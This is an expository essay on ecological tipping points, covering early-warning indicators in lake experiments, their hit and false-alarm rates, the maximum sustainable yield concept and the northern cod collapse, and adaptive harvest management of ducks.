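Michael Pace led a second experiment in 2015 (Pace and colleagues, 2017). Unlike the first, it included a manager who would act on the warning. From 1 June the team added phosphorus and nitrogen to Peter Lake every day to cause a bloom of algae. The daily dose of phosphorus was 3 milligrams per square metre, about ten times the natural supply. Paul Lake again received nothing, and a third lake received nutrients continuously. After 28 days the indicators exceeded limits the team had set in advance, and the team stopped adding nutrients to Peter Lake.

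According to the University of Virginia, algae in Peter Lake then fell quickly to about the level in the unfertilised lake, while the third lake developed a large bloom. Pace said the warning came "more than two weeks prior to the bloom".

This is the best evidence that a warning of this kind can guide a successful intervention. But *Long-term studies and reproducibility* (Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, 2019) reports that chlorophyll in Peter Lake averaged 15.6 milligrams per cubic metre during the fertilised weeks of 2015, compared with averages of 1.7 to 9.7 in most summers without added nutrients. The algae were already well above normal when the team stopped adding nutrients, so a manager who had simply watched chlorophyll might also have noticed.

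Peter Lake had also responded weakly to fertiliser in 2013 and 2014, when the additions lasted all summer and totalled at least two and a half times as much as in 2015. The water was unusually brown in those two years, which probably held the algae back. The lake might therefore have failed to produce a large bloom in 2015 even if the team had kept adding fertiliser. The comparison with the third lake makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the two lakes may respond differently.

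The recovery also doesn't prove that the team pulled Peter Lake back from a fold, because cutting off nutrients also reduces algae in a lake with only one stable state. Batt and colleagues compare the bloom to a different kind of tipping point, a *Hopf bifurcation*, at which a steady state gives way to regular oscillations. The recovery rate falls to zero there too, so the same indicators should rise. A manager therefore can't tell from a rise in the indicators which kind of change is coming, or whether it would be hard to reverse.

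### How a shift can arrive without warning

The derivation above describes a system that stays near one equilibrium while small disturbances push it and its driver changes slowly, but many ecosystems don't behave this way.

Some populations cycle or fluctuate chaotically instead of settling at a resting point. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed in 2010 that models with such dynamics can shift abruptly without any rise in the usual indicators, because they have no resting point whose λ could approach zero.

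Boerlijst and colleagues found in 2013 that a warning can be missing even at an ordinary fold. A system with several species or age groups has a separate recovery rate for each independent direction in which a disturbance can push it, and only one of these rates goes to zero at a fold. If this slow direction is a change in the ratio of young fish to adults that leaves the total the same, a survey of total numbers would show normal recovery right up to the collapse. The warning is also missing if the weather never pushes the system in the slow direction. To choose the right measurement, a manager would already need to know a good deal about the approaching shift.

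O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, classified changes in the plankton of nine lakes over periods of up to several decades. They looked separately at the algae and at the zooplankton that eat them, which gives 18 cases. Only four fitted the pattern of a fold, each in a different lake. In Lake Kinneret in Israel, for instance, the algae fitted it but the zooplankton did not.

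A shift caused by a large shock also comes without warning. When an epidemic tips the model stock at a steady harvest pressure of 2.0, λ stays at −0.47 and the indicators stay flat until the epidemic hits. If the driver changes too fast, the system passes the tipping point before the indicators have time to respond. At c = 2.5 the return time is more than five years, so a fleet that doubles its effort within five years would pass the tipping point before the record included one full recovery.

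Short records are a problem even when everything else is right. The sampling error of an autocorrelation ρ, estimated from n measurements, is roughly the square root of (1 − ρ²)/n. Suppose biologists survey the model stock once a year for 25 years at c = 2.0 and 25 more at c = 2.5. The true autocorrelations are 0.62 and 0.83, a difference of about 0.2, and the sampling error of that difference is about 0.19. Reducing the error to half the difference would take about a century of surveys at each pressure. Lake sensors avoid this problem because algae recover in days, so a single summer covers many recovery times. Fish stocks and forests recover much more slowly and need much longer records.

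In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings proposed estimating an indicator's error rates before using it. The analyst fits one model in which stability stays constant and another in which it declines, simulates many records from each, and counts how often the indicator correctly distinguishes the two sets of records. Common indicators made serious errors even when the assumptions favoured them.

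In a separate 2012 paper, Boettiger and Hastings described a bias in the historical evidence, which is that researchers had mostly tested indicators on systems that had already collapsed. They simulated systems whose stability never declined and selected the few that had jumped to another state by chance. These few tended to show rising variance and autocorrelation before the jump. This is to be expected, because a stock that happens to drift over the boundary first spends time close to it, where the pull back toward equilibrium is weak and fluctuations last longer. An indicator can therefore look good on past collapses without being able to predict a collapse. They called this the prosecutor's fallacy, after the courtroom error of confusing the chance of the evidence given guilt with the chance of guilt given the evidence.

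### Hits and false alarms in field records

Gsell (2016) tested four common indicators on five freshwater systems that had gone through a well-understood, lasting shift. Most cases showed some warning, occasionally long in advance, but the indicators often disagreed, so an observer would have had trouble knowing which to trust.

Burthe and colleagues (2016) examined 126 long-term records of 55 kinds of marine and freshwater organisms, whether or not the records showed a dramatic change. They looked for turning points in abundance and for rises in variance or autocorrelation, and counted how often the two occurred together. Warnings followed by turning points made up 9 percent of cases for variance and 13 percent for autocorrelation. The rest were warnings with no turning point, or turning points with no warning. Rising variance came before only about a fifth of the turning points. This is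 a harsh test, because many turning points in abundance don't involve a fold, and theory doesn't predict a warning before those. But a manager looking at a fish count doesn't know which kind of change is coming either.

O'Brien and colleagues addressed this objection by first identifying which changes looked like folds. This left 44 records that led up to such a shift and 242 that did not. They also prepared the data in the way that gave each method the best chance of detecting the shifts. The table gives their central estimates for the indicator that performed best overall, which combines data on many kinds of plankton, and for EWSNet, a neural network built to recognise approaching transitions. The hit rate is the share of records with a coming shift that triggered an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other records that did.

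| Detector | Data | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best combined indicator | monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Best combined indicator | yearly | 70% | 48% |
| EWSNet, unscaled training data | monthly | 92% | 80% |
| EWSNet, unscaled training data | yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled training data | monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, scaled training data | yearly | 8% | 3% |

An alarm that goes off at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so the gap between the two columns shows how much better than chance a method does. The first version of EWSNet caught nearly every shift because it raised the alarm for nearly every lake, and on yearly data it raised it slightly more often when no shift was coming. The estimates are uncertain, particularly for the combined indicators, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the classification of the lakes is a best guess.

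Suppose that 10 lakes in 100 are heading for a shift and a manager uses the best combined indicator on yearly data. The indicator will raise about 50 alarms, of which 7 are real. The chance of a shift is therefore 14 percent after an alarm and 6 percent without one. If a precaution reliably prevents the shift, it is worth taking when it costs less than the cost of the shift multiplied by the chance of the shift. So the alarm changes the decision only if a shift would cost between about 7 and 17 times as much as the precaution. Below that range the precaution is not worth taking even after an alarm, and above it the precaution is worth taking even without one.

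Warnings have worked better in fertilised lakes, where researchers know what is driving the change and take daily measurements. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, reported on six whole-lake enrichments that produced five blooms. In all but one case, at least one indicator changed before the peak. Pace (2017), in *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss*, reported that large blooms triggered more warnings than weak ones.

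*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* pooled such experiments with records from years without added nutrients, which made it possible to estimate false-alarm rates too. The standard deviation raised an alarm 2.5 to 8.3 times as often when a lake was heading for a bloom as when it was not. Autocorrelation's rate of true alarms was no higher than its rate of false alarms for any variable measured. This is a problem for the theory, because autocorrelation is the more direct measure of slow recovery. The variance may be rising in these lakes partly because algae are becoming more abundant, and larger populations fluctuate more.

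Spatial warning signals have a mixed record. Near a tipping point, neighbouring patches of a lake should become more alike, while differences across the lake should grow. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found both changes before an induced bloom, but saw neither in an unfertilised lake. In the later evaluation, the spatial statistics gave little or no warning.

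### What machine learning has added

Systems close to a fold behave in much the same way, whatever they consist of. In 2021, Thomas Bury and colleagues used this similarity to train a neural network on hundreds of thousands of artificial records generated from random equations. Some records approached a fold or another kind of tipping point and others didn't, and the network learned to tell them apart. It outperformed variance and autocorrelation on most of the ecological and climate models they tried, and on several real records. It could also indicate which kind of tipping point was coming, which the older statistics can't do.

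EWSNet rests on the same idea, and it performed poorly on the nine lakes. Its developers recommend further training on data that resemble the target system, but O'Brien and colleagues skipped that step to test whether the tool works off the shelf. They also noted that producing suitable training data requires a good model of the lake, and that a manager who has one may learn more from it than from EWSNet.

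Dylewsky and colleagues tested how well such detectors work on systems they weren't trained on. They simulated three systems that form spatial patterns. Two were meant to resemble drylands losing their vegetation, and the third was the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists use to study sudden changes of order. They calculated statistics such as variance and spatial correlation from each simulation and trained networks on them. The networks scored close to 1, which is perfect classification, on the system they were trained on. On other systems, some did almost as well and some fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

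The transfer also worked better in one direction than the other. A network trained on a simple vegetation model did well on a second system, but one trained on the second system did badly on the vegetation model. Dylewsky and colleagues suspect that all three systems share the same warning signs but show them at different strengths. If so, a network trained on strong signs sets its threshold too high to detect weak ones. Three simulated systems are too few to confirm this explanation. Still, a detector's score on simulated collapses is a poor guide to how well it will work on a manager's own ecosystem, unless the simulations closely resemble that ecosystem.

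### Lead time and response time

A correct warning is useful only if it arrives while the manager can still act. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) studied this in *Turning back from the brink*, using a model of a lake fishery in which two drivers could cause a regime shift. The drivers were angling, which an authority can cut quickly, and shoreline building, which destroys habitat that recovers only gradually.

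Managers could avert a shift driven by angling even after it had begun, but for one driven by shoreline building, restoration had to begin at least 45 years before the onset, according to Environmental Research Web (2009), a science news site. The indicators rose sharply only once a shift was under way, which was early enough to help with angling but decades too late for shoreline building. Biggs concluded that waiting for visible damage before acting is a bad policy in systems like these. The 2015 experiment was a best case because Pace's team controlled the nutrient supply and could stop it at once, whereas a government trying to reduce fertiliser runoff from farmland cannot.

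Better indicators might add some lead time. Contamin and Ellison (2009) compared six indicators in a model of a lake filling with nutrients, and the one based on fast fluctuations in the record gave the most warning. Biggs and colleagues suggested defining a critical level for an indicator, so that managers need not wait for a clear trend. In *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms*, Tassone, Foster and Maas (2026) found that such fixed thresholds detected more blooms than trend tests did, with longer lead times and fewer false alarms. Indicators based on the lake's metabolism, meaning how much oxygen its organisms produce and consume, caught 86 percent of blooms, but the main early signals were water temperature and chlorophyll, which sensors measure directly.

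In the harvest model, the speed of the response can decide whether the stock recovers. Suppose the pressure, c, has risen to 2.62, just past the fold, and the stock has fallen to 4.0 when the warning comes. Lowering c by 0.02 a year stops the decline after about five years, at a biomass of 3.8, and the stock then recovers. If the manager can lower c by only 0.01 a year, the decline continues and the stock falls below 1 within twenty years. The slower reduction would have saved the stock if it had begun less than two years earlier, at a biomass of 4.1. Few fish surveys could detect that difference of about 2 percent in stock size.

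## What goes wrong when managers push a living system towards a single target?

A late warning matters most when managers already run a system close to its limit, as twentieth-century fisheries managers often planned to do. For each stock, governments aimed at a single target, the largest catch it could supply every year. Off Newfoundland, even a more cautious target failed because managers misjudged how many fish there were.

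### The largest catch a stock can sustain

Fisheries scientists call this number the *maximum sustainable yield*, or MSY. Its origins were partly political. *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused* (Pauly and Froese, 2020) traces the first version to 1949, when the American official W. M. Chapman published a bell-shaped curve of catch against fishing effort. Chapman put the Pacific tuna that American boats wanted on the "inadequate" side of the curve, and the Alaska salmon that Japan wanted on the "excessive" side. The curve's shape had no theoretical basis, but according to the historian Carmel Finley, the US State Department pushed for an international fisheries policy based on MSY between 1949 and 1955.

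In 1954, M. B. Schaefer supplied the biological model, now called the Schaefer model, which is the simple stock equation given earlier. Its growth term, r · B · (1 − B/K) for a stock of B tonnes, is the *surplus production*, the weight a stock adds in a year after replacing the fish that die naturally. Suppose the growth rate r is 0.4 and the largest possible stock K is 1,000,000 tonnes. The surplus is zero when there are no fish and when the stock is at K. Its slope, r · (1 − 2B/K), reaches zero at half of K, so the surplus peaks when the stock is 500,000 tonnes. The peak surplus is rK/4, or 100,000 tonnes a year.

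What happens next depends on how the manager takes the catch. With a quota fixed in tonnes, the stock can rest only where surplus equals quota:

| Fixed quota (tonnes a year) | Stable stock | Unstable boundary | Largest sudden loss the stock survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 724,000 | 276,000 | 62% |
| 90,000 | 658,000 | 342,000 | 48% |
| 99,000 | 550,000 | 450,000 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | none |
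| 110,000 | none | none | no resting point |

A quota of 110,000 tonnes exceeds the surplus by at least 10,000 tonnes every year, whatever the size of the stock, but the collapse is slow to show. An initially unfished stock would still hold about 600,000 tonnes after ten years of this quota, 487,000 after twenty and 367,000 after thirty. The recorded catch would stay at 110,000 tonnes a year until the fortieth year, when the fleet could no longer fill its quota.

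A quota of exactly 100,000 tonnes isn't safe either. If a bad winter cuts the stock from 500,000 to 450,000 tonnes, the surplus drops to 99,000 and the stock keeps shrinking. A fleet that takes a fifth of the stock each year has the same average catch in good conditions, but after the bad winter it takes only 90,000 tonnes. Because the stock grows by 99,000, it recovers.

Larkin (1977), in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*, argued that managing for maximum sustained yield sets catches too high for populations that vary from year to year. He also argued that a fleet could not take the maximum from every species at once, since some species eat others and the same nets catch many of them. The least productive local populations would disappear first. The heaviest possible catch is also not necessarily the most profitable or the most beneficial to fishing communities.

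Pauly and Froese once criticized MSY but changed their minds. They call Larkin's epitaph for it premature and blame most of the damage on misuse. One misuse was to add a parameter to Schaefer's model that let the best stock size fall well below half of K, which makes a depleted stock look healthier. Several major countries managed for 30 to 40 percent of K. Another misuse was to calculate a single MSY for many separate populations. Managers did this with orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that gathers on undersea mountains. Fish on one mountain don't replenish those on the next, and many of the gatherings collapsed.

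Pauly and Froese want maximum sustainable yield (MSY) to serve as a limit rather than a target, because a manager who aims exactly at it and succeeds will still have a stock below the right size about half the time. This answers the objection about risk. They concede that a fishery cannot take the maximum yield from every species at once, and their examples include cod and the sprat that cod eat in the central Baltic.

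### When the index falls more slowly than the fish

A rule that lets boats catch a fixed share of a fish stock requires an estimate of the stock's size. One cheap way to estimate it is from *catch per unit of effort*, such as tonnes per boat per day. This index would fall in proportion to the number of fish if boats searched at random. But skippers look for shoals, and some fish keep forming dense shoals as their numbers drop, so the index can stay high while the stock shrinks.

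Suppose the index is proportional to the square root of biomass. When three quarters of the fish are gone, the index has fallen by only 50 percent, because the square root of a quarter is a half. Fisheries scientists call such an index *hyperstable*.

The error can make an otherwise sound rule fail. Suppose the managers of the imaginary stock calibrated their index when there were 800,000 tonnes of fish, and set each quota at a fifth of the estimated stock. When the true figure is 200,000 tonnes, they believe it is 400,000 and allow a catch of 80,000, but the stock produces a surplus of only 64,000. A quota set this way exceeds the surplus at every stock size, so the fishery collapses. With an accurate index, the stock would have settled at 500,000 tonnes under the same rule and produced the maximum yield.

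### Northern cod

Fishers caught northern cod off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland for about five centuries before the stock collapsed. In *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, Schijns, Froese and colleagues (2021) fitted a version of the Schaefer model to the catch record from 1508 to 2019. They estimated the stock's carrying capacity at 6.0 million tonnes and its maximum sustainable yield at 380,000 tonnes a year, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 490,000. European factory trawlers arrived in the mid-twentieth century, and in 1968 the reported catch reached 810,000 tonnes.

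In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles, and most foreign boats left. Schijns and colleagues estimate that the remaining stock could then have supported a cautious catch of about 200,000 tonnes a year. Instead, Canada subsidised its own trawler fleet, which replaced the foreign boats.

Canada's official goal in those years was to catch roughly a fifth of the fishable stock each year, which was more cautious than MSY. The fleet took a much larger share, partly because assessors overestimated the stock. In *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, Walters and Maguire (1996) warned that overestimation is a major risk when assessors use commercial catch rates as an index of stock size. They also pointed out that optimistic long-term forecasts encourage people to build too many boats.

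The cod's behaviour fits the hyperstable pattern. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, a 1996 paper by the biologist Jeffrey Hutchings, examined how densely the fish were packed as the stock declined. Hauls of more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent of the total until 1992 and then dropped to zero. A skipper who could find the remaining dense shoals would have had little reason to suspect a collapse.

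In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) tried other mathematical relationships between catch rate and stock size, and re-estimated the historical stock from research surveys alone. Commercial catch rates had inflated the official estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. The square-root example therefore describes a real hazard, but probably explains only a small part of this case.

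The Canadian government closed the fishery on 2 July 1992. *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries* (Hutchings, 2022) recounts that the stock had shrunk by as much as 95 percent since the early 1960s, and that 30,000 to 40,000 people lost their jobs. In a press release, the minister forecast a recovery within two years, with a graph showing the stock growing about tenfold by 1994. Nobody had peer-reviewed the forecast. When government scientists objected, they learned that the graph was already in the minister's briefing material.

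Biologists still disagree about how much of the collapse to blame on fishing. The 1996 paper named overfishing as the only significant cause. The government at first blamed cold water, but Hutchings objected that cod had survived longer cold periods in the nineteenth century with no obvious effect on catches. But Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing peaked between 1992 and 1994, at a rate that would leave about 8 percent of the older fish alive after a year. Capelin, the small fish that cod depend on for food, had collapsed in 1991. The department says it doesn't fully understand what drives such large changes in natural deaths.

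Both accounts may be partly right. Hutchings argues that a small population is more vulnerable to cold and hunger than a large one, so decades of heavy fishing could have made an ordinary cold spell dangerous. Holling had reasoned the same way about Lake Michigan's trout.

Spawning cod reached their lowest level in 1995 and remained scarce for well over a decade. Schijns and colleagues blame the catches of 400 to 13,000 tonnes a year that continued after 1992. They may be right about the first decade. But since 2004, by the department's estimate, fishing has killed less than 5 percent of the older cod each year, while other causes have usually killed several times as many. A shortage of capelin therefore looks like the more important obstacle to recovery in the later years.

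The commercial fishery reopened in 2024. The assessment of March 2026 estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, 2.3 times the limit below which Canada considers a stock to be in danger. ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium* (2026) reported that the government then raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. The department projects a 44 percent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than it is now if catches are about 64,000 tonnes, a little above the new quota.

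Part of the improvement came from changing the limit. The department's 2020 update put the stock at 48 percent of the limit. After adopting a new assessment method and a new limit, the department put the 2022 stock at 120 percent of the new limit, although it also reports that the spawning stock was stable from 2016 to 2024. It acknowledges that the stock's apparent status has improved more than the growth in biomass justifies.

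A lower limit may be correct if the sea now supports fewer cod. It may also reflect a *shifting baseline*, in which each generation of scientists takes the depleted stock it grew up with as normal. When Schijns and colleagues used only the data from 1970 onward, their estimate of K fell from 6.0 to 3.0 million tonnes, though the two uncertainty ranges overlap. The current Canadian limit implies that about 600,000 tonnes of spawning cod would give the maximum yield, whereas the five-century record implies about 3 million tonnes of cod of all ages. Counting only spawners explains some of this difference, but hardly all of it. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) therefore objects to the label "healthy", while the fishers' union welcomed it.

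### The harvest chooses which fish breed

Cod also matured at a younger age during the collapse. Hunger can cause this, and so can evolution, as the Eastern Baltic cod suggest. Researchers can rarely separate the two causes using field records, so David Conover and Stephan Munch of Stony Brook University ran an experiment in 2002 with the Atlantic silverside, a small fish that completes a generation in a year.

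Stony Brook University's *A fish eye view of management through an evolutionary lens* (2002) describes an experiment in which researchers removed 90 percent of the adults in each generation from six captive fish populations. They took the largest fish from two populations, the smallest from two, and a random selection from the other two. Taking the largest fish gave the heaviest catch at first, but within four generations it gave less than random harvesting because the survivors carried genes for slower growth. Taking the smallest fish had the opposite effect. The paper presented the result as a warning that fishery management plans ignore evolution.

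A rule that maximises this year's catch can therefore lower r in the manager's equation. If selection reduced r in the imaginary stock from 0.4 to 0.35, the maximum yield would fall from 100,000 to 87,500 tonnes. The old quota of 90,000 tonnes, once comfortably below the maximum, would then exceed it, and the stock's growth could not replace the catch at any stock size.

Few real fisheries remove 90 percent of the adults at once, as the experiment did. *Darwinian fisheries science needs to consider realistic fishing pressures* simulated more realistic harvests and found that the experiment had produced 2.5 to 5 times as much change as those harvests would over the same number of generations. But over 30 generations, the realistic harvests produced a comparable change. The criticism is therefore about how quickly the change happens, and 30 generations of cod take well over a century.

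In a 2009 follow-up, Conover, Munch and Arnott stopped the selective harvest after five generations, when it had left a twofold difference in yield between populations. Over the next five generations, the fish that had become smaller grew larger again, slowly but measurably, so enough genetic variation had survived for evolution to reverse. Practical Fishkeeping's *Keeping largest fish causes smaller adults to evolve* reports their estimate that full recovery would take about 12 generations. That is three to eight decades in many harvested species. The estimate assumes that recovery continues at the observed rate, but Conover and colleagues expected it to slow towards the end. Recovery in the sea also depends on whether anything favours large fish once the fishing stops. The captive silversides recovered faster than the simulated cod described earlier.

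### Suppressing the ups and downs

Managers who want a steady yield usually try to remove whatever makes it vary. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, argued that this tends to fail in a typical way. For example, an agency may succeed for years in putting out every forest fire. Meanwhile, dead wood accumulates, people build houses among the trees, and the agency gets better at putting out fires but pays less attention to the forest. Eventually a fire starts that nobody can put out. The early success contributes to this failure because it removes the small fires that used to clear the fuel and leaves the agency with less reason to look for trouble.

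Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" was that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation in a system. Most of the support came from case histories, which are open to the objection that people write about the failures. Hillebrand and colleagues raised the same objection about thresholds. The rule also doesn't specify which variation is critical.

Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) made part of the argument precise in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*. They simulated three ecosystems, each with two stable states, and in each compared a manager who smoothed out variation over a few years with one who didn't.

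The first ecosystem was a model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus enters from a sewage plant. Without disturbances, the water stays clear as long as the yearly input is below 1.47 grams per square metre. The plant's operator offset recent surges by releasing slightly more or less than usual. These adjustments reduced the variation in water quality over periods shorter than about six years but increased it over longer ones. With them, the lake also began to lose its clear state at lower phosphorus inputs.

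In the fishery model, the manager adjusted the catch to keep it steady from year to year, and the stock collapsed at a lower fishing pressure than it did without the adjustments. On the simulated rangeland, ranchers cut or burned woody plants to keep the supply of grass even. As they added cattle, the grass disappeared altogether at densities where it would only have thinned gradually without the cutting and burning.

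Smoothing reduces variation at one timescale but increases it at others. Engineers know a version of this problem in linear control systems as *Bode's law*, and compare it to a waterbed that rises in one place when someone pushes it down in another. In a fishery, smoothing makes single bad years milder but makes long runs of bad years more severe. A fish stock can usually recover from one bad year, but a run of mildly bad years can shift it into a different stable state.

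The outcome also depends on what the manager holds steady. In the Schaefer model, a fixed quota keeps the catch constant, so every shock changes the size of the stock instead. Taking a fixed share of the stock protects the fish but makes the catch vary. Fishing companies with loans to repay may well prefer the constant catch.

Smoothing causes other problems. Managers learn how an ecosystem works partly by watching it under different conditions, so they learn very little from a lake always held at the same level. They also can't use rising variance as a warning if they are suppressing it. Carpenter and colleagues add that moderate stress favours hardy organisms, and that a system tuned to familiar disturbances may cope badly with a new one. Their example is the Goulburn-Broken catchment in Australia, where irrigated agriculture became well adapted to market and weather fluctuations affecting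 a few valuable crops while salt built up in the groundwater.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a small family of models, and that ecologists have no theory for nonlinear systems as complete as Bode's law. In the fishery model, steadying the catch also raised its average slightly, so smoothing was not the only cause of the earlier collapse. But the model gave the same kind of result when the manager smoothed only the environmental disturbances.

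A more practical objection is that variation is dangerous too. A small loss can tip a stock that is already close to a fold, so its manager would be foolish to welcome more disturbance. Carpenter and colleagues recommend tolerating variation within safe boundaries, which helps only if somebody knows roughly where those boundaries are. The advice is therefore easiest to follow when a system is well inside its limits, where it makes sense for managers to let it vary and learn from the results.

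### Conditions that last only while someone works at them

Managers can suppress a change for so long that the condition they are maintaining can no longer last without them. Ecologists call this a *coerced regime*. Swedish authorities have spread lime in thousands of lakes since the 1970s to counteract acid rain. The limed lakes can support fish, but where the surrounding soil is still acid, the water will turn acid again if the liming stops.

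A coerced regime may look just like a self-sustaining one. They differ in how much effort it takes to maintain them, and whether that effort is rising or falling. A manager can tell them apart by pausing treatment in a few places and watching what happens, which is the same persistence test that Beisner and colleagues described for experiments. A lake that stays healthy after several untreated years no longer needs treatment. If it deteriorates, the manager learns what would happen if a budget cut ended the treatment.

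Permanent upkeep does not seem to be a problem in itself. A wheat field is a coerced regime, and few people regard farming as a pathology. Liming can also be a sensible way to gain time while governments reduce the emissions that cause the acid. Fire suppression is worse because it adds fuel every year, so the harm from eventually stopping keeps growing, whereas a farmer who stops ploughing gets weeds.

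### Was the target at fault, or the politics?

Many fisheries scientists would blame these failures more on governments than on targets, and the history of northern cod supports that view well. Canada aimed to catch about a fifth of the stock but caught much more. The government paid for the trawlers and publicised a recovery forecast that its own scientists rejected. Shelton wrote in *The weakening role of science in the management of groundfish* (2007) that the link between science and decisions had weakened in eastern Canada's fisheries. Some countries that enforced scientific limits have since rebuilt their stocks, so a numerical target doesn't make failure inevitable.

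The two explanations are harder to separate than this suggests. Walters and Maguire argue that an error in the scientific forecast can create the political problem, because people build boats for a catch that never arrives, and every later cut then threatens jobs and loans. A target at the top of the yield curve also needs accurate assessments and fleets that comply with it, and managers seldom have either. In the imaginary sea, the 110,000-tonne quota would have wiped out the fish even if it had been perfectly enforced.

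Choosing a different target helps more than giving up targets. Pauly and Froese suggest keeping stocks near 60 percent of K. For the imaginary stock, that means taking 16 percent of the fish each year instead of 20, which yields 96,000 tonnes, only 4 percent below the maximum. If the assessors believe there are twice as many fish as there are, managers aiming to take 20 percent actually take 40 and gradually fish the stock out. Managers aiming for 16 percent take 32, which is far too much, but the stock settles at 200,000 tonnes and they have time to discover the mistake.

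Walters and Maguire proposed relying less on the estimate of stock size. If a government closes a large part of the fishing grounds, boats can reach only a limited share of the stock, however many fish the assessors believe are there. Closures work less well for fish that move around a lot, since they may leave the closed area and be caught.

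## What is adaptive management, and has it worked?

In *adaptive management*, managers treat each decision partly as a test of how the system works, and use the results to revise later decisions. Holling and colleagues set out the approach in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed the mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Most attempts to run the full cycle of experiment and revision have stopped before anyone carried out an experiment. Fisheries that adopted only the feedback loop, in which managers adjust the next catch after each new survey, have a much better record.

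### The cycle, with numbers

Managers begin by agreeing on objectives with the people who depend on the system. Scientists then write down rival models of how the system works and assign each a probability. They use each model to predict the effects of each possible action. The managers act and monitor the result, and the scientists raise the probabilities of the models that predicted it best. The managers then use the updated probabilities to choose the next action.

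Take the imaginary stock from the previous section, with K at 1,000,000 tonnes, and suppose that scientists disagree about its growth rate. Under a fast model r is 0.4, and under a slow model it is 0.2. A fleet that takes a share h of the fish every year will eventually settle at a yearly catch of

Y = h · K · (1 − h/r)

as long as h is below r. The best share is 20 percent if the fast model is right and 10 percent if the slow one is. With a weight of 0.5 on each, the share with the highest average catch is 13.3 percent.

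The stock now stands at 500,000 tonnes, so the fleet takes about 67,000. The fast model predicts 533,000 tonnes next year and the slow model 483,000. The survey finds 533,000. If surveys of this stock are typically off by about 34,000 tonnes, that finding is three times as likely under the fast model as under the slow one. Bayes' rule gives the new weight on the fast model:

(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

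The slow model keeps 0.25, and the best share rises from 13.3 to 16 percent.

Few real surveys are this precise. If the typical error were 100,000 tonnes, the same finding would be only 1.13 times as likely under the fast model as under the other, and the fast model's weight would rise from 0.50 to 0.53. A manager relying on such surveys would need many years to tell which model was right.

### Learning by accident or by experiment

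In *passive* adaptive management, managers take the action that looks best under the current weights on the rival models, and learn from the result. In *active* adaptive management, they sometimes choose an action partly because the models predict different outcomes for it. They may give up some catch this year to learn something that improves later catches.

Passive learning depends heavily on luck. Sainsbury (1991), in *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery*, pointed out that it relies on mistakes and outside events to change conditions enough to be informative. For example, fishing in the North Sea fell sharply during the First World War, and the response of the fish showed that overfishing was real.

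### Ducks since 1995

The best-known passive programme sets the rules for duck hunting in the United States. Each year the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service chooses among a few packages, each setting a season length and daily bag limit. When the programme began in 1995, the liberal package copied the rules from 1979–84, the moderate package those from 1985–87, and the restrictive package those from 1988–93. The objective for mallards is to maximise the total harvest over the long term, which requires keeping plenty of mallards alive.

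The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes the yearly routine. A computer calculates the best package for every combination of duck numbers, habitat conditions and model weights. After the decision, each model predicts the next breeding population. Survey crews then count the ducks, and the models that predicted well get more weight.

The first four models for mid-continent mallards combined the possible answers to two disputed questions. One was whether hunting deaths are *additive*, meaning they add to natural deaths, or *compensatory*, meaning natural deaths fall to offset them. The other was whether breeding success drops strongly or weakly as the population grows. Each model started with a weight of 0.25.

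Within a few years, the counts had reduced the weight on the compensatory models to almost nothing. But biologists also found that the models tended to predict too many ducks, and they revised the set in 2002. After that, the evidence favoured weak effects of crowding on breeding, while the question about hunting deaths remained more open. The current method estimates the strength of both effects directly instead of picking among four models, and it accounts for the uncertainty when choosing a package.

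Settling the objectives also took negotiation. In 2003 the Flyway Councils, which represent the states along each migration route, asked the agency to rule out a closed season whenever there were at least 5.5 million mallards. In 2008 the agency stopped counting Alaskan birds as part of this population. Subtracting them gave a threshold of 5.25 million, but in simulations that threshold made closed seasons 70 percent more frequent. The agency chose 4.75 million instead, which kept the strategy performing as it had before.

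In 2015, Fred Johnson, a biologist who helped design the programme, reviewed its first twenty years with colleagues. They credited it with making the annual argument over regulations less bitter and with adding a good deal to what is known about ducks. It is harder to tell whether the programme has increased duck numbers, because there is no comparable continent without it. The agency has also offered liberal seasons in the middle of the continent since the late 1990s, so hunting pressure has varied little, which limits what managers can learn about the effects of hunting.

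A new population model can affect hunting limits more than a change in the number of ducks. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2023) reported 2.22 million northern pintails and recommended a limit of one per hunter per day. A year later the survey found only 1.97 million, but the recommended limit rose to three under the agency's new strategy, which used a new population model. The new model may well be better, but as with the revised limit for northern cod, hunters and other outsiders cannot easily tell improved science from a lower standard.

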